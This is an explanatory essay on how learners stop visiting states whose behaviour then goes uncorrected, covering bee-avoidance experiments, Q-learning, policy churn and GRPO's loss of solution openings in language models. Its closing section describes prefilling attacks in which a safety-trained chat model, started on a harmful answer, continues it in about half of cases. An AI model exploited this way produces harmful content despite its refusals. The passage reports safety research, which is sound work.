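A player stung a few times by bees with spots and antennae may conclude that all spotted bees sting. Avoiding them prevents every further sting but also means missing a third of the friendly bees, and the player gets no evidence of that loss. Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model made the same mistake when it got feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, so a shortage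 of information can't explain the mistake.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports a later, larger series of experiments. According to the summary in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20% of people who got feedback only on the bees they approached learned the true two-feature rule, and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. A player counted as following a rule if at least 30 of their 32 test decisions agreed with it. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that most people who saw every outcome found the true rule. Rich and Gureckis also tried making the outcomes partly random, hiding some features, and giving each bee its own distinguishing marks, but none of these changes helped people find the true rule. Any changes that made one-feature rules less common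 also made the true rule less common.

The finding has held up. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful ones. In one of them, from 2023, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, used an easier task with three features and also varied the order of the first 24 bees. These are the shares of people following each rule in the final test:

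| Feedback | Order of the first bees | True rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bees | Random | 72% | 5.3% |
| All bees | Dangerous bees before some friendly kinds | 72% | 8% |
| Approached bees only | Random | 48% | 21.3% |
| Approached bees only | Dangerous bees before some friendly kinds | 40% | 42.7% |

An unlucky order doubled the share of trapped people when feedback depended on their choices and made little difference when it didn't. A third order, which showed every friendly kind before the first dangerous one, did not trap a smaller share of people than random order did.

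Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees took away a point and the rest gave three. This made the one-feature rule much less common relative to the true one, although in their second experiment only about 27% of people in this condition found the true rule. They suggest that losses make people pay closer attention. The asymmetry alone would predict much the same result. With reversed payoffs, someone using a one-feature rule approaches eight of every 16 bees, and half of those sting. The rule now overvalues some bees instead of undervaluing them, so people who follow it see evidence against it. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

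### Watching someone else

People caught in a learning trap rarely escape on their own. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, cites earlier data in which fewer than 5% escaped despite extensive further practice. Outside the laboratory, though, people can see what others choose, even if they don't see how those choices turn out.

Budiono and colleagues let trapped players watch a partner who was in fact a computer program. A third of the 25 who watched a partner using the true rule learned it, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. When players also read a description of the partner's rule, 80% learned it. A partner stuck on the other one-feature rule helped less, although such a partner approaches the bees that the trapped player wrongly avoids. Under 10% escaped after only watching this partner's choices, and just over 30% did when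 they also read its rule.

Hayes and colleagues got better results without a description, perhaps because their participants watched 32 choices in a row before playing again. Nearly 40% of trapped players found the true rule after watching someone use it, and about 30% found it after watching someone make the opposite mistake. In a follow-up, *How does social learning affect trapped learners?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) found that people who correctly worked out their partner's rule almost always adopted it. Most stayed trapped because they couldn't work out the rule, not because they distrusted the partner.

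### Corrective feedback in Q-learning

A Q-learner also acts on its own value estimates, usually picking the action with the highest one. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) examines when acting this way corrects errors in the estimates, and calls this "corrective feedback". A corrective gradient differs in that it acts on behaviour.

In a problem with only one step, called a bandit, feedback works well at correcting overestimates, which are the errors most likely to mislead the learner. If the learner overrates an action, it takes the action, sees the actual reward and lowers its estimate. Underestimates can persist because the learner tends to avoid actions it underrates, which is the hot stove effect again.

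In tasks with more than one step, even overestimates may survive, because the training target for an action includes an estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is wrong, visiting the first state more often only moves the action's estimated value closer to a wrong target. The learner has to correct the later state's estimate first, and it may visit that state much less often. For example, in a binary tree 10 choices deep with rewards only at the ends, a learner choosing at random passes through the root in every episode but reaches any particular end in about one episode in 1,000.

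A tabular learner can handle this as long as the rare visits continue, because a correction made at the end of the tree stays in the table until the learner can use it to update the states above. A neural network or other function approximator shares its parameters across all states, so training on common states can overwrite what it learned from rare ones.

For example, suppose a learner can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or move to state B, where it collects 1. Suppose also that its network has to give B the same value as state C, which is worth 0 and occurs 99 times as often in the data. The shared estimate that minimises the squared error is 0.01, so the learner takes the 0.5, however many times it has visited B. B then disappears from the data and the estimate falls to 0. If the learner had stored each state's value separately in a table, a single visit could have set B's value to 1.

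This network can't represent both values at once, but a better network doesn't fully solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues construct a family of problems with 2^*H* states in which the approximator can represent the best values almost perfectly. Q-learning on its own data still needs a number of fitting rounds that grows like γ^(−*H*), if it converges at all. With γ = 0.9 and *H* = 100, that expression is about 38,000. A replay buffer of all past data doesn't remove the problem. Exploration isn't the obstacle either, because the learner has every transition available and its visits affect only how the transitions are weighted.

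DisCor reports similar failures in small simulated problems, again with every transition supplied. Under on-policy weighting, the error in the values fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero. This happened less often with a replay buffer, but training was unstable, and the policy sometimes got worse after nearly reaching the best return. The paper's remedy, also called DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On several simulated robot-arm tasks, it raised the final success rate by about 50% over soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method. But like the natural policy gradient, it can't help with a state that is missing from the data.

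### A false estimate or a bad habit

Two people might turn down every invitation to give a talk for different reasons. One is a decent speaker who once had a hostile audience and now expects every talk to go badly. The other speaks badly and knows it. If the first accepts an invitation, the talk will probably go better than expected. The second will give another bad talk, as predicted, and needs practice rather than better information about how talks go.

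Avoidance keeps a false estimate from being corrected in the first case and a bad behaviour in the second. The room is an example of the second. If the learner does the bad act on 99% of visits, its average reward there is −0.98. An estimate of −0.98 is therefore accurate, and the learner is right to stay out given how it would behave inside. The estimate would be wrong only if it were treated as the room's value under every possible behaviour.

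This changes what it takes to escape. In the example with the safe and risky options, a learner that quit after losing its first round has an even chance of getting +2 if it tries once more, which would raise its average to 0.5 and bring it back to the better option. One more visit to the room has a 99% chance of yielding −1, almost exactly what the learner expected, and only a 1% chance of including the good act. Full feedback wouldn't help in the same way either. A beekeeper learns something new on hearing that the avoided bee was friendly, but showing a learner at the door the reward it would have received for entering confirms that it should stay out. It would need to be shown the reward for a different act inside.

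The distinction is clearest for on-policy learners, because they value a state by what their current policy would do there. A Q-learner values a state by the action with the highest estimated value. If it estimated the good act correctly, it would value the room at +1 and go in. A Q-learner's bad habit in the room therefore depends on a false estimate of some action, so the two cases are no longer distinct.

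The bee experiments are about false estimates. Harvesting is the only action available at a hive, so people can't act wrongly once they are there. The experiments are good evidence that people stop collecting the information that would correct their estimates, even when they have no wish to protect a belief. They support the claim about protected behaviour only by analogy, because in both cases current choices determine later data. The rates at which people fall into the trap, or escape it by watching someone else, don't apply to protected behaviour.

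Rarely visiting the room can also keep an outdated estimate of its value in place. Suppose something other than visits to the room reduces the rate of the bad act there from 99% to 10%. The average reward for a visit would now be +0.8, but a learner that enters once in 1,000 episodes will be slow to correct its old estimate of −0.98.

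## What still changes in states the learner never visits

The calculations for the room treated each state separately, as a table does. In a neural network, states share parameters, so training elsewhere can change what the learner would do in the room. This is a serious objection to the argument so far because it seems to put every behaviour within reach of training, but nothing guarantees that the behaviour changes for the better.

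### One update, seen from an unvisited state

Let *u* be an unvisited state and *b* something the policy might do there. A batch contains actions *a*ᵢ in states *s*ᵢ with advantages *A*ᵢ. With step size η, the update moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

When the parameters move a short distance, log π(*b*|*u*) changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

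$$\Delta\log\pi(b\mid u)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i A_i\,\big\langle \nabla\log\pi(b\mid u),\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive if making *a*ᵢ more likely in *s*ᵢ also makes *b* more likely in *u*, and negative if it makes *b* less likely. In a table the two gradients involve different entries, so the inner product is zero and the probability of *b* in *u* doesn't change. In a network the inner product is rarely exactly zero. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models, with whole answers in place of single actions.

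The formula does not include the reward for doing *b* in *u*. Its advantages all come from visited states, and *u* enters only through the network's representation of it.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between action *b* and an alternative, and the logit of *b* is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The visited state *s* has features (1, 0) and the unvisited state *u* has features (1, 1). If *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1.2, the policy chooses *b* 73% of the time in *s* and would choose it 90% of the time in *u*. A penalty in *s* that lowers *w*₁ by 0.5 reduces the probability of *b* in *u* to about 85%. A reward in *s* that raises *w*₁ by 0.5 increases it from 90% to about 94%. Neither change depends on whether *b* is a good action in *u*, and *w*₂ never changes because only *u* has the second feature.

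A stronger habit also moves less. If *b* starts at 99% in *u*, the same penalty leaves it at 98.4%.

### A corridor before the room

Sharing parameters can make a large difference in the room example. Suppose the learner passes through a corridor at the start of every episode and can do the same bad act there, for the same rewards of −1 and +1. The logit of the bad act is *w*₁ in the corridor and *w*₁ + *w*₂ in the room. The probability of the bad act starts at 50% in the corridor and 99% in the room, and the learner enters the room half the time.

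The learner can't avoid the corridor, so training there keeps lowering *w*₁. With the corridor's updates alone, the probability of the bad act in the room falls to one half after about 54 units of time, and the probability of entering the room never drops below about 0.06. The room's own updates speed up this recovery a little. Without the corridor, recovery took about 10²¹ units of time.

Reversing the rewards in the corridor makes the act right there, while it remains wrong in the room. After the same 54 units, the learner does it 99% of the time in the corridor and would do it about 99.99% of the time in the room. By then it is also avoiding the room, so its return improves even as its tendency to do the wrong thing there gets stronger.

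### Policy churn and interference

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured these side effects in real networks, using two agents that learn action values on 15 Atari games. After a single update, the action with the highest estimated value changed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. The first agent used only 32 recorded moves per update. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

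In "The Phenomenon of Policy Churn", churn dropped sharply when a linear function replaced the deep network. An exact table method in the toy game Catch reached the best policy with very little change in total. The paper attributes churn to noisy updates acting on a network in which each update can affect every state.

The 9% figure doesn't measure how fast a bad habit in an unvisited state would disappear. Schaul and colleagues sampled states from the agent's memory of past play, so the agent had visited all of them. The figure also counts swaps between nearly tied actions, which a tiny change in values can cause. Churn fell when they used an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest, and late in training on Catch, most changes came in states where the choice of action made no difference. A strongly preferred action should therefore last much longer than the average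 suggests.

Churn can also change whether the learner visits a state at all. One of the agents still learned well in many of the games after the researchers turned off its random moves early in training. When they also stopped it from acting on its constantly changing network, performance collapsed in most games. Incidental changes to the network can apparently send a learner back to states it had stopped visiting, at least when it only weakly prefers to avoid them.

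In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO. PPO limits how far each sample can push the policy, but only at the states in the batch, so the policy can move beyond that limit at other states. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing the policy's outputs on a second batch of states. With networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised the average return on a simulated walking task from about 3,014 to 4,917. This suggests that the incidental changes were not mostly improvements, because suppressing improvements should have made the agent worse.

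*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration that behaviour can change in a state the learner has stopped visiting. Interference means that learning in one state damages what the learner knew about another. The experiment trained an agent in one room of a grid world, then moved it permanently to a second room where the best route ran in the opposite direction. The network's performance in the first room collapsed, even though it received the room number as an input and so had the information to tell the rooms apart. A linear learner with separate features for each room kept its performance.

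The collapse happened because the second room rewarded the opposite behaviour. If the agent had learned a bad route in the first room, the same transfer might have improved it.

However, sharing parameters doesn't guarantee any transfer. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a controller that multiplies a state vector by a matrix whose entries all start at zero. Every state uses the same matrix, but each update is built from the state vectors the controller has encountered. They proved that in any state at right angles to all of those vectors, the controller's output stays at zero throughout training. They also constructed a system that moves the controller through every direction from a single starting point. Because training passes through those directions, the controller also does well from new starting points.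 With 5 dimensions and 50 steps, its error there is at most about 2% of the error without any transfer.

Networks can fail in the same way in practice. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes earlier tests of trained agents in game states that could not occur in training because the number of enemies was different. Some of the agents never left the start and kept trying to walk into a wall.

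### What moves in a language model

In a language model, an update made in one context can change behaviour in another through the last layer, which computes each token's logit from a feature vector that summarises the context. If the model samples token *a* in context *s* with a positive advantage, the update to this layer raises the logit of *a* in another context *u* in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how closely such vectors align and found an average of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

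When the vectors align like this, rewarding a token in one context tends to promote it in others, whether or not it belongs there. Another part of the update, which passes through the earlier layers, can distinguish contexts better, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on it. *TraPO* (2025) goes further and assumes that correct and incorrect answers have almost unrelated gradients, in which case little would transfer between them.

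Nguyen and colleagues tracked the transfer while training Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They had each model write four solutions per problem before training, then measured how likely those solutions remained during training. The effect of an update on solutions outside the batch grew as training went on, and correct solutions from the original model became less likely. The share of probability changes that exceeded PPO-style limits stayed stable in the training batch but kept rising for the saved solutions.

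Part of that decline is unavoidable. On average, no model gives samples a higher log-probability than the model that generated them, so any change to the policy tends to make its old answers less likely. Results on problems the models did not train on are better evidence of harm. On Minerva, a benchmark of such problems in science and mathematics, GRPO raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on a single attempt from 16.8% to 24.0%, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. The Llama model's share rose slightly on the same test, so this doesn't happen every time.

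The Qwen models could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. On the training problems, reasoning in words worked better at first, and training made the models use it more. They also used it more on Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate. As with the corridor, a reward in visited states made the less successful behaviour more likely in unvisited ones.

But on-policy training often changes other behaviour very little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with hardly any loss of old ones, while supervised training to a similar level caused much larger losses. The best predictor of these losses was how far the model's output distribution on the new task had moved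 from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This explained 71% of the variation in losses for language models. They attribute this to on-policy learners reinforcing answers they already give, which lets them improve without moving far from the original model.

Later work weakens the link between on-policy data and reduced forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO, but only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, showed that step size and batch size account for much of the difference. In one tool-use experiment, gentler supervised training scored 1 percentage point lower on the new skill but 9 points higher on the old ones. An on-policy method also caused severe forgetting with aggressive settings. Keeping changes to the model small seems to matter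 more than where the data come from.

These benchmarks measure behaviour in unvisited states, since they use prompts the model did not train on. But they average over thousands of questions, so they can miss a large change in one narrow behaviour. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) measured the probability a model gives to the text of its prompts, which training never exercises. That probability kept drifting throughout reinforcement learning, even while the KL divergence on the model's responses stayed nearly flat. Keeping the trained behaviour close to the original therefore doesn't prevent other behaviour from changing.

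It isn't clear that larger models avoid the problem. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that learning without forgetting requires enough capacity, but its evidence comes mostly from experiments with models of up to 46 million parameters. Tang and Berseth found more churn when they enlarged PPO's networks.

### Actions the learner doesn't sample

A batch can also miss actions in a state that the learner visits all the time. The probabilities of these actions still change, even when the policy is stored as a table, because the probabilities in a state have to add up to one.

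If the learner samples action *a* with advantage *A*, the softmax update changes the logit of *a* by η*A*(1 − *p*ₐ) and the logit of every other action *v* by −η*A p*ᵥ. A penalty makes *A* negative, so it raises the logits of all the other actions, and raises the most likely of those actions the most. The table shows one large update, where η times the size of the penalty is 1.

| Action | Before | After a penalty on the second action | After a penalty on the first action |
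|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| Second | 20% | 5.6% | 28.0% |
| Third | 9% | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| Fourth | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Penalizing the second action also makes the third and fourth less likely, although the learner never tried them. For a small step, an unsampled action becomes more likely only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared action probabilities minus *p*ₐ, the probability of the penalized action. When the second action is penalized, this threshold is about 34%, so only the leading action becomes more likely. Penalizing the leading action makes the threshold negative, so every other action becomes more likely.

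Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove the result about logits in *Beyond the Sampled Token* and call it the squeeze effect. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. Rewards also concentrate probability, because the policy samples its most likely action most often and so reinforces it most often. When a rare action earns a reward, it gains little probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives that the change in a sampled token's probability is proportional to that probability, apart from a factor that depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

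Every answer in a GRPO group starts in the same state, and the group's advantages add up to zero. At the first token, the side effects on an unsampled token's logit therefore cancel exactly if all answers have equal weight in the update. The unsampled token's probability still falls if answers that began with more likely tokens scored well, because the update raises those tokens' logits.

Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics. Under GRPO, the most likely token became even more likely relative to the others. Training on penalties alone slowed this but didn't stop it. In a small artificial task with six correct sequences of three actions, the model trained with GRPO ended up producing only one of them.

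This can suppress a rare bad action without the learner ever being penalised for it, but it can suppress a rare good action just as easily. If a bad action is already the most likely one in a state, penalties on the less likely actions make it even more likely, until the learner samples it and is penalised.

### Which way will an unvisited behaviour go?

The formula suggests four outcomes for a bad behaviour *b* in an unvisited state *u*.

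| Outcome | When to expect it | What a test in *u* would show |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Training penalises *b* in visited states that the network represents much like *u* | *b* becomes less likely |
| Strengthening | Training rewards *b* in such states | *b* becomes more likely |
| Preservation | Visited states have little in common with *u*, or training changes the model very little | *b* stays about as likely |
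| Erosion | Many unrelated updates push *b* in different directions | *b* drifts, and differently in each training run |

Erosion can strengthen *b* as well as weaken it, so it isn't a slow form of correction. Suppose *b* starts at 90% in *u* and each of 20 updates moves its logit by 0.5, up or down at random. Its probability then has about a 13% chance of ending below 50% and the same chance of ending above 99%.

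The formula describes a single small step and may not hold over a long training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the gradients often change so little during fine-tuning that a first-order approximation still works. But Nguyen and colleagues measured a growing influence, which suggests that the inner products can change substantially. A prediction made at the start of training therefore needs to be checked later.

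A tester can check directly what the learner does in *u* by putting it there. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes ways to do this in games, both for states the agent could reach but doesn't and for states it could never reach. With a language model, the tester can write the prompt and the beginning of the answer, then let the model continue. How often *b* occurs in ordinary use doesn't show whether the learner would still do *b* in *u*, because that frequency also falls when the learner merely stops getting into *u*. In the number puzzle Countdown, for instance, a model could still carry out solution paths that it had stopped entering.

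To find out why *b* changed in *u*, a developer could train two copies of the learner and, in one copy only, reverse the reward for *b* in a group of visited states similar to *u*. If *b* becomes less likely in *u* in one copy and more likely in the other, those states are causing the change. If it falls by the same amount in both, something else is the cause, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the effect is consistent or just drift.

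## Evidence from language models: openings no longer taken

When all of a language model's answers in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no update. If each answer succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers fail is (1−*p*)^*G*. With *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 8, this is about 92%, so the model learns nothing from most groups even though it can sometimes solve the problem.

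*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with about a billion parameters worked on school mathematics problems. When the prompt only described the required format, 62.6% of the model's answers followed it and 0.08% were correct. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. When the prompt also contained three worked examples, 18.3% of the model's answers were correct, and about 80% of groups could produce an update.

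Groups in which every answer succeeds produce no update either. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group is uniform, with all failures or all successes, as (1−*p*)^*G* + *p*^*G*. With eight answers per group, more than half of all groups are uniform if *p* is below about 8% or above about 92%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which 85% of groups gave no update at the worst point. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update for a prompt scales with the standard deviation of its group's scores, so a single success makes a big difference. The standard deviation is 0 for a uniform group, 0.33 for one success in eight, and 0.5, the maximum, for four.

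An all-failure group differs from an unvisited state because the model does reach the prompt, but every answer earns the bad score. These scores correct nothing because the group contains no better answer to compare them with. Sampling more answers fixes this, since a model with *p* = 0.01 would produce at least one success about 95% of the time if it gave 300 answers instead of eight. The developer can also see the failure, because the scores are all zero. With an unvisited state, the scores may be perfect. A model that always solves a problem by the same route gets every answer right, and its scores don't show what it would do on any other route.

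A model can change even when the advantage is zero. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and *ExTra* (2026) points out that this penalty still acts when all the rewards in a group are equal. But it only pulls the model back towards the original, whether or not the original was any good.

### Countdown: access and execution

In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, with 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. A computer can list every solution to such a puzzle, so researchers can count the ones a model has stopped finding. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used such counts to work out where in an answer reinforcement learning loses solutions.

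They sorted solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator. Both solutions above open with "4 ×", and others open with "5 −", "7 ×" or "9 −". The chance of solving a puzzle through a particular opening *b* is then a product:

$$P(\text{solve via } b) = P(\text{open with } b)\times P(\text{finish}\mid b)$$

Zhou and Li call the first factor access and the second execution. They measured access by letting the model answer freely, and execution by writing the opening themselves and letting the model continue. A model that never writes "4 ×" never visits the states that follow it, so execution after that opening is behaviour in unvisited states.

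They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with PPO and tested it on 150 puzzles it had not trained on:

| Training step | Accuracy on one attempt | Puzzles solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The untrained model found few solutions partly because less than 3% of its output followed the required format. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it by two thirds, while accuracy on a single attempt rose more than fivefold. At step 275 the model still found slightly more solutions than before training, so the loss is relative to step 50.

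The narrowing also occurred on puzzles the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. At step 275, it failed to solve another 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. A public series of GRPO checkpoints showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 12.1% to 42.9% while the share of solutions found fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

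Most of the change happened at the opening. Zhou and Li measured the log-probability the model assigned to each token in 1,530 valid solutions at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, it fell by an average of 4.50 per token up to the first operator, making a typical token about 90 times less likely. After the first operator, it fell by only 0.28 per token, a factor of about 1.3.

Zhou and Li then supplied openings to the model at step 275. When the model began on its own, it completed a solution with a given opening 1.8% of the time. When they wrote that opening for it, it completed a solution 21.2% of the time. Choosing at random among the possible continuations would succeed about 7% of the time, so the model was doing real arithmetic after the opening.

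The twelvefold increase probably overstates how much skill the model had stopped using. Part of the increase is automatic, because a model given an opening doesn't have to choose it from several. The test also used a neutral text template in which the model solved only 6.0% of puzzles by any route, compared with 28.5% in its usual format. The supplied opening may have helped partly by getting the model started in an unfamiliar format.

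In a smaller test that bears more directly on unvisited states, Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but didn't use once in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the model completed a solution 47.5% of the time at step 50 and 52.9% of the time at step 275. The difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8 to +19 percentage points. But there is no sign that the model lost the ability to use these openings after it stopped choosing them.

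Across all 359 openings Zhou and Li compared, execution improved by 10.7 percentage points between the two checkpoints (interval 7.3 to 14.3). A table with a separate entry for every state couldn't have improved after an opening it no longer used. In the network, arithmetic practice after common openings apparently carried over to rare ones, much as practice in the corridor carried over to the room.

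### Why the openings disappeared

Zhou and Li explain the narrowing with a simplified model in which each opening *b* has a probability *q*_*b* and a fixed success rate μ_*b*. With a softmax over openings, the derivative of the expected score with respect to the logit of *b* is

$$q_b\,(\mu_b-\bar\mu)$$

where μ̄ is the policy's average success rate. This is the table formula again, with an opening in place of an action. Suppose one opening succeeds 40% of the time and all the others 20%. If the model chooses the better opening half the time, the derivative is 0.05. If it chooses that opening once in 100 attempts, the derivative is about 0.002, although the opening is just as good, and most groups of eight don't contain it at all.

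When all openings work equally well, the exact derivative is zero for each of them, so the reward doesn't push the policy to drop any. The policy can still lose some through chance in sampling, because an opening that happens to succeed early becomes more common and is then reinforced more often. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and reports less variety among correct solutions after training in 14 of 15 comparisons.

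### Getting the openings back

If the model has lost access and kept execution, changing how it begins should bring solutions back. Zhou and Li tried several changes to the model from step 275, with 64 attempts on each of 100 puzzles:

| Change | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
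| Sample more randomly | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Blend layers 20–28 with their weights from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the layers raised the share of solutions by 37% without a measurable loss of accuracy. Taking half the attempts from the earlier model recovered more solutions but lost much of the accuracy. In another test, Zhou and Li used the solver to list the workable openings and divided the attempts evenly among them. This method found 7.7 percentage points more of the solutions than free sampling with the same number of tokens. At step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own, the method gave no significant advantage.

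The larger gains all came from something outside the current policy, either an earlier copy of the model or a solver that could supply the openings. Asking the model for variety did little. A developer with neither an earlier checkpoint nor a solver may therefore struggle to recover the lost openings, even if the model could still use them.

The pattern also appears in ordinary mathematics problems, where no solver can list every way to reach the answer. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the task is to work out how many cookies someone baked last year from this year's total. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the model did so in none of its 64 answers. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model no longer used, trained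 models reached the correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, a harder set.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the openings this much. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised training, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% over these stages, while the variety of its first calculations barely changed. On Countdown, a model given supervised training on several solutions per puzzle found 70.9% of the solutions at 33.3% accuracy, while the late GRPO checkpoint found 26.8% at 42.9% accuracy.

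### How many problems stay within reach

Countdown might be an unusually bad case, since a model needs only one solution to score. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) applied a less demanding test to larger benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and code. They gave models the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 16,384 attempts per question, and counted how many questions each version solved at least once.

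| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Across six such comparisons, the trained models still solved between 93% and 99% of the questions that their starting models had solved. In every comparison, the trained model lost more questions than it gained, but for the larger models both numbers were small.

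Some of this turnover is chance. A question that a model solves on average once in *n* attempts has about a 63% chance of being solved at least once in any *n* attempts, so it can appear lost or gained when nothing has changed. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

These figures are consistent with the much larger losses in Countdown, because a question counts as solved if the model still finds one route to the answer. Zhou and Li's model kept 64% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50 but only 31% of the individual solutions.

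The training method matters here too. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics data, once with supervised training and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Supervised training caused no net loss of solvable questions on any of six benchmarks, while DAPO caused a net loss on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher with a single attempt per question (40.8% against 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

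### Safety training and the first few words

An opening that a model abandons in mathematics is mostly a lost opportunity, but in safety training the states it stops visiting can contain behaviour that developers wanted to remove.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The paper also compared each model with a version that had not gone through safety training, using harmful answers to the same requests. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of these answers and similar probabilities to the later ones.

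They trace this partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward depends on answers that the model itself writes. If the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches a state partway through a harmful answer, so training hardly ever penalises what it would do there. Refusing at once is the equivalent of walking away from the door. Supervised examples leave the same gap, because the people who write them don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse.

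Changing only the opening is also an easy way to raise the reward. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began its answers with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The model had already learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested what harmful behavior remained after safety training by having Llama-2-7B-Chat continue harmful answers that had already been started. The model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Its refusals at the start of an answer had not revealed this behavior.

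Once a model refuses in every sampled answer, GRPO can't correct the later states either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) shows that safety prompts which a model always passes or always fails give no update, and treats this as a reason to leave them out of training. Leaving out a prompt that the model always passes does no harm as long as the model keeps passing it, but the perfect score covers only the states that the model reached in its own answers.

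### Recovery examples

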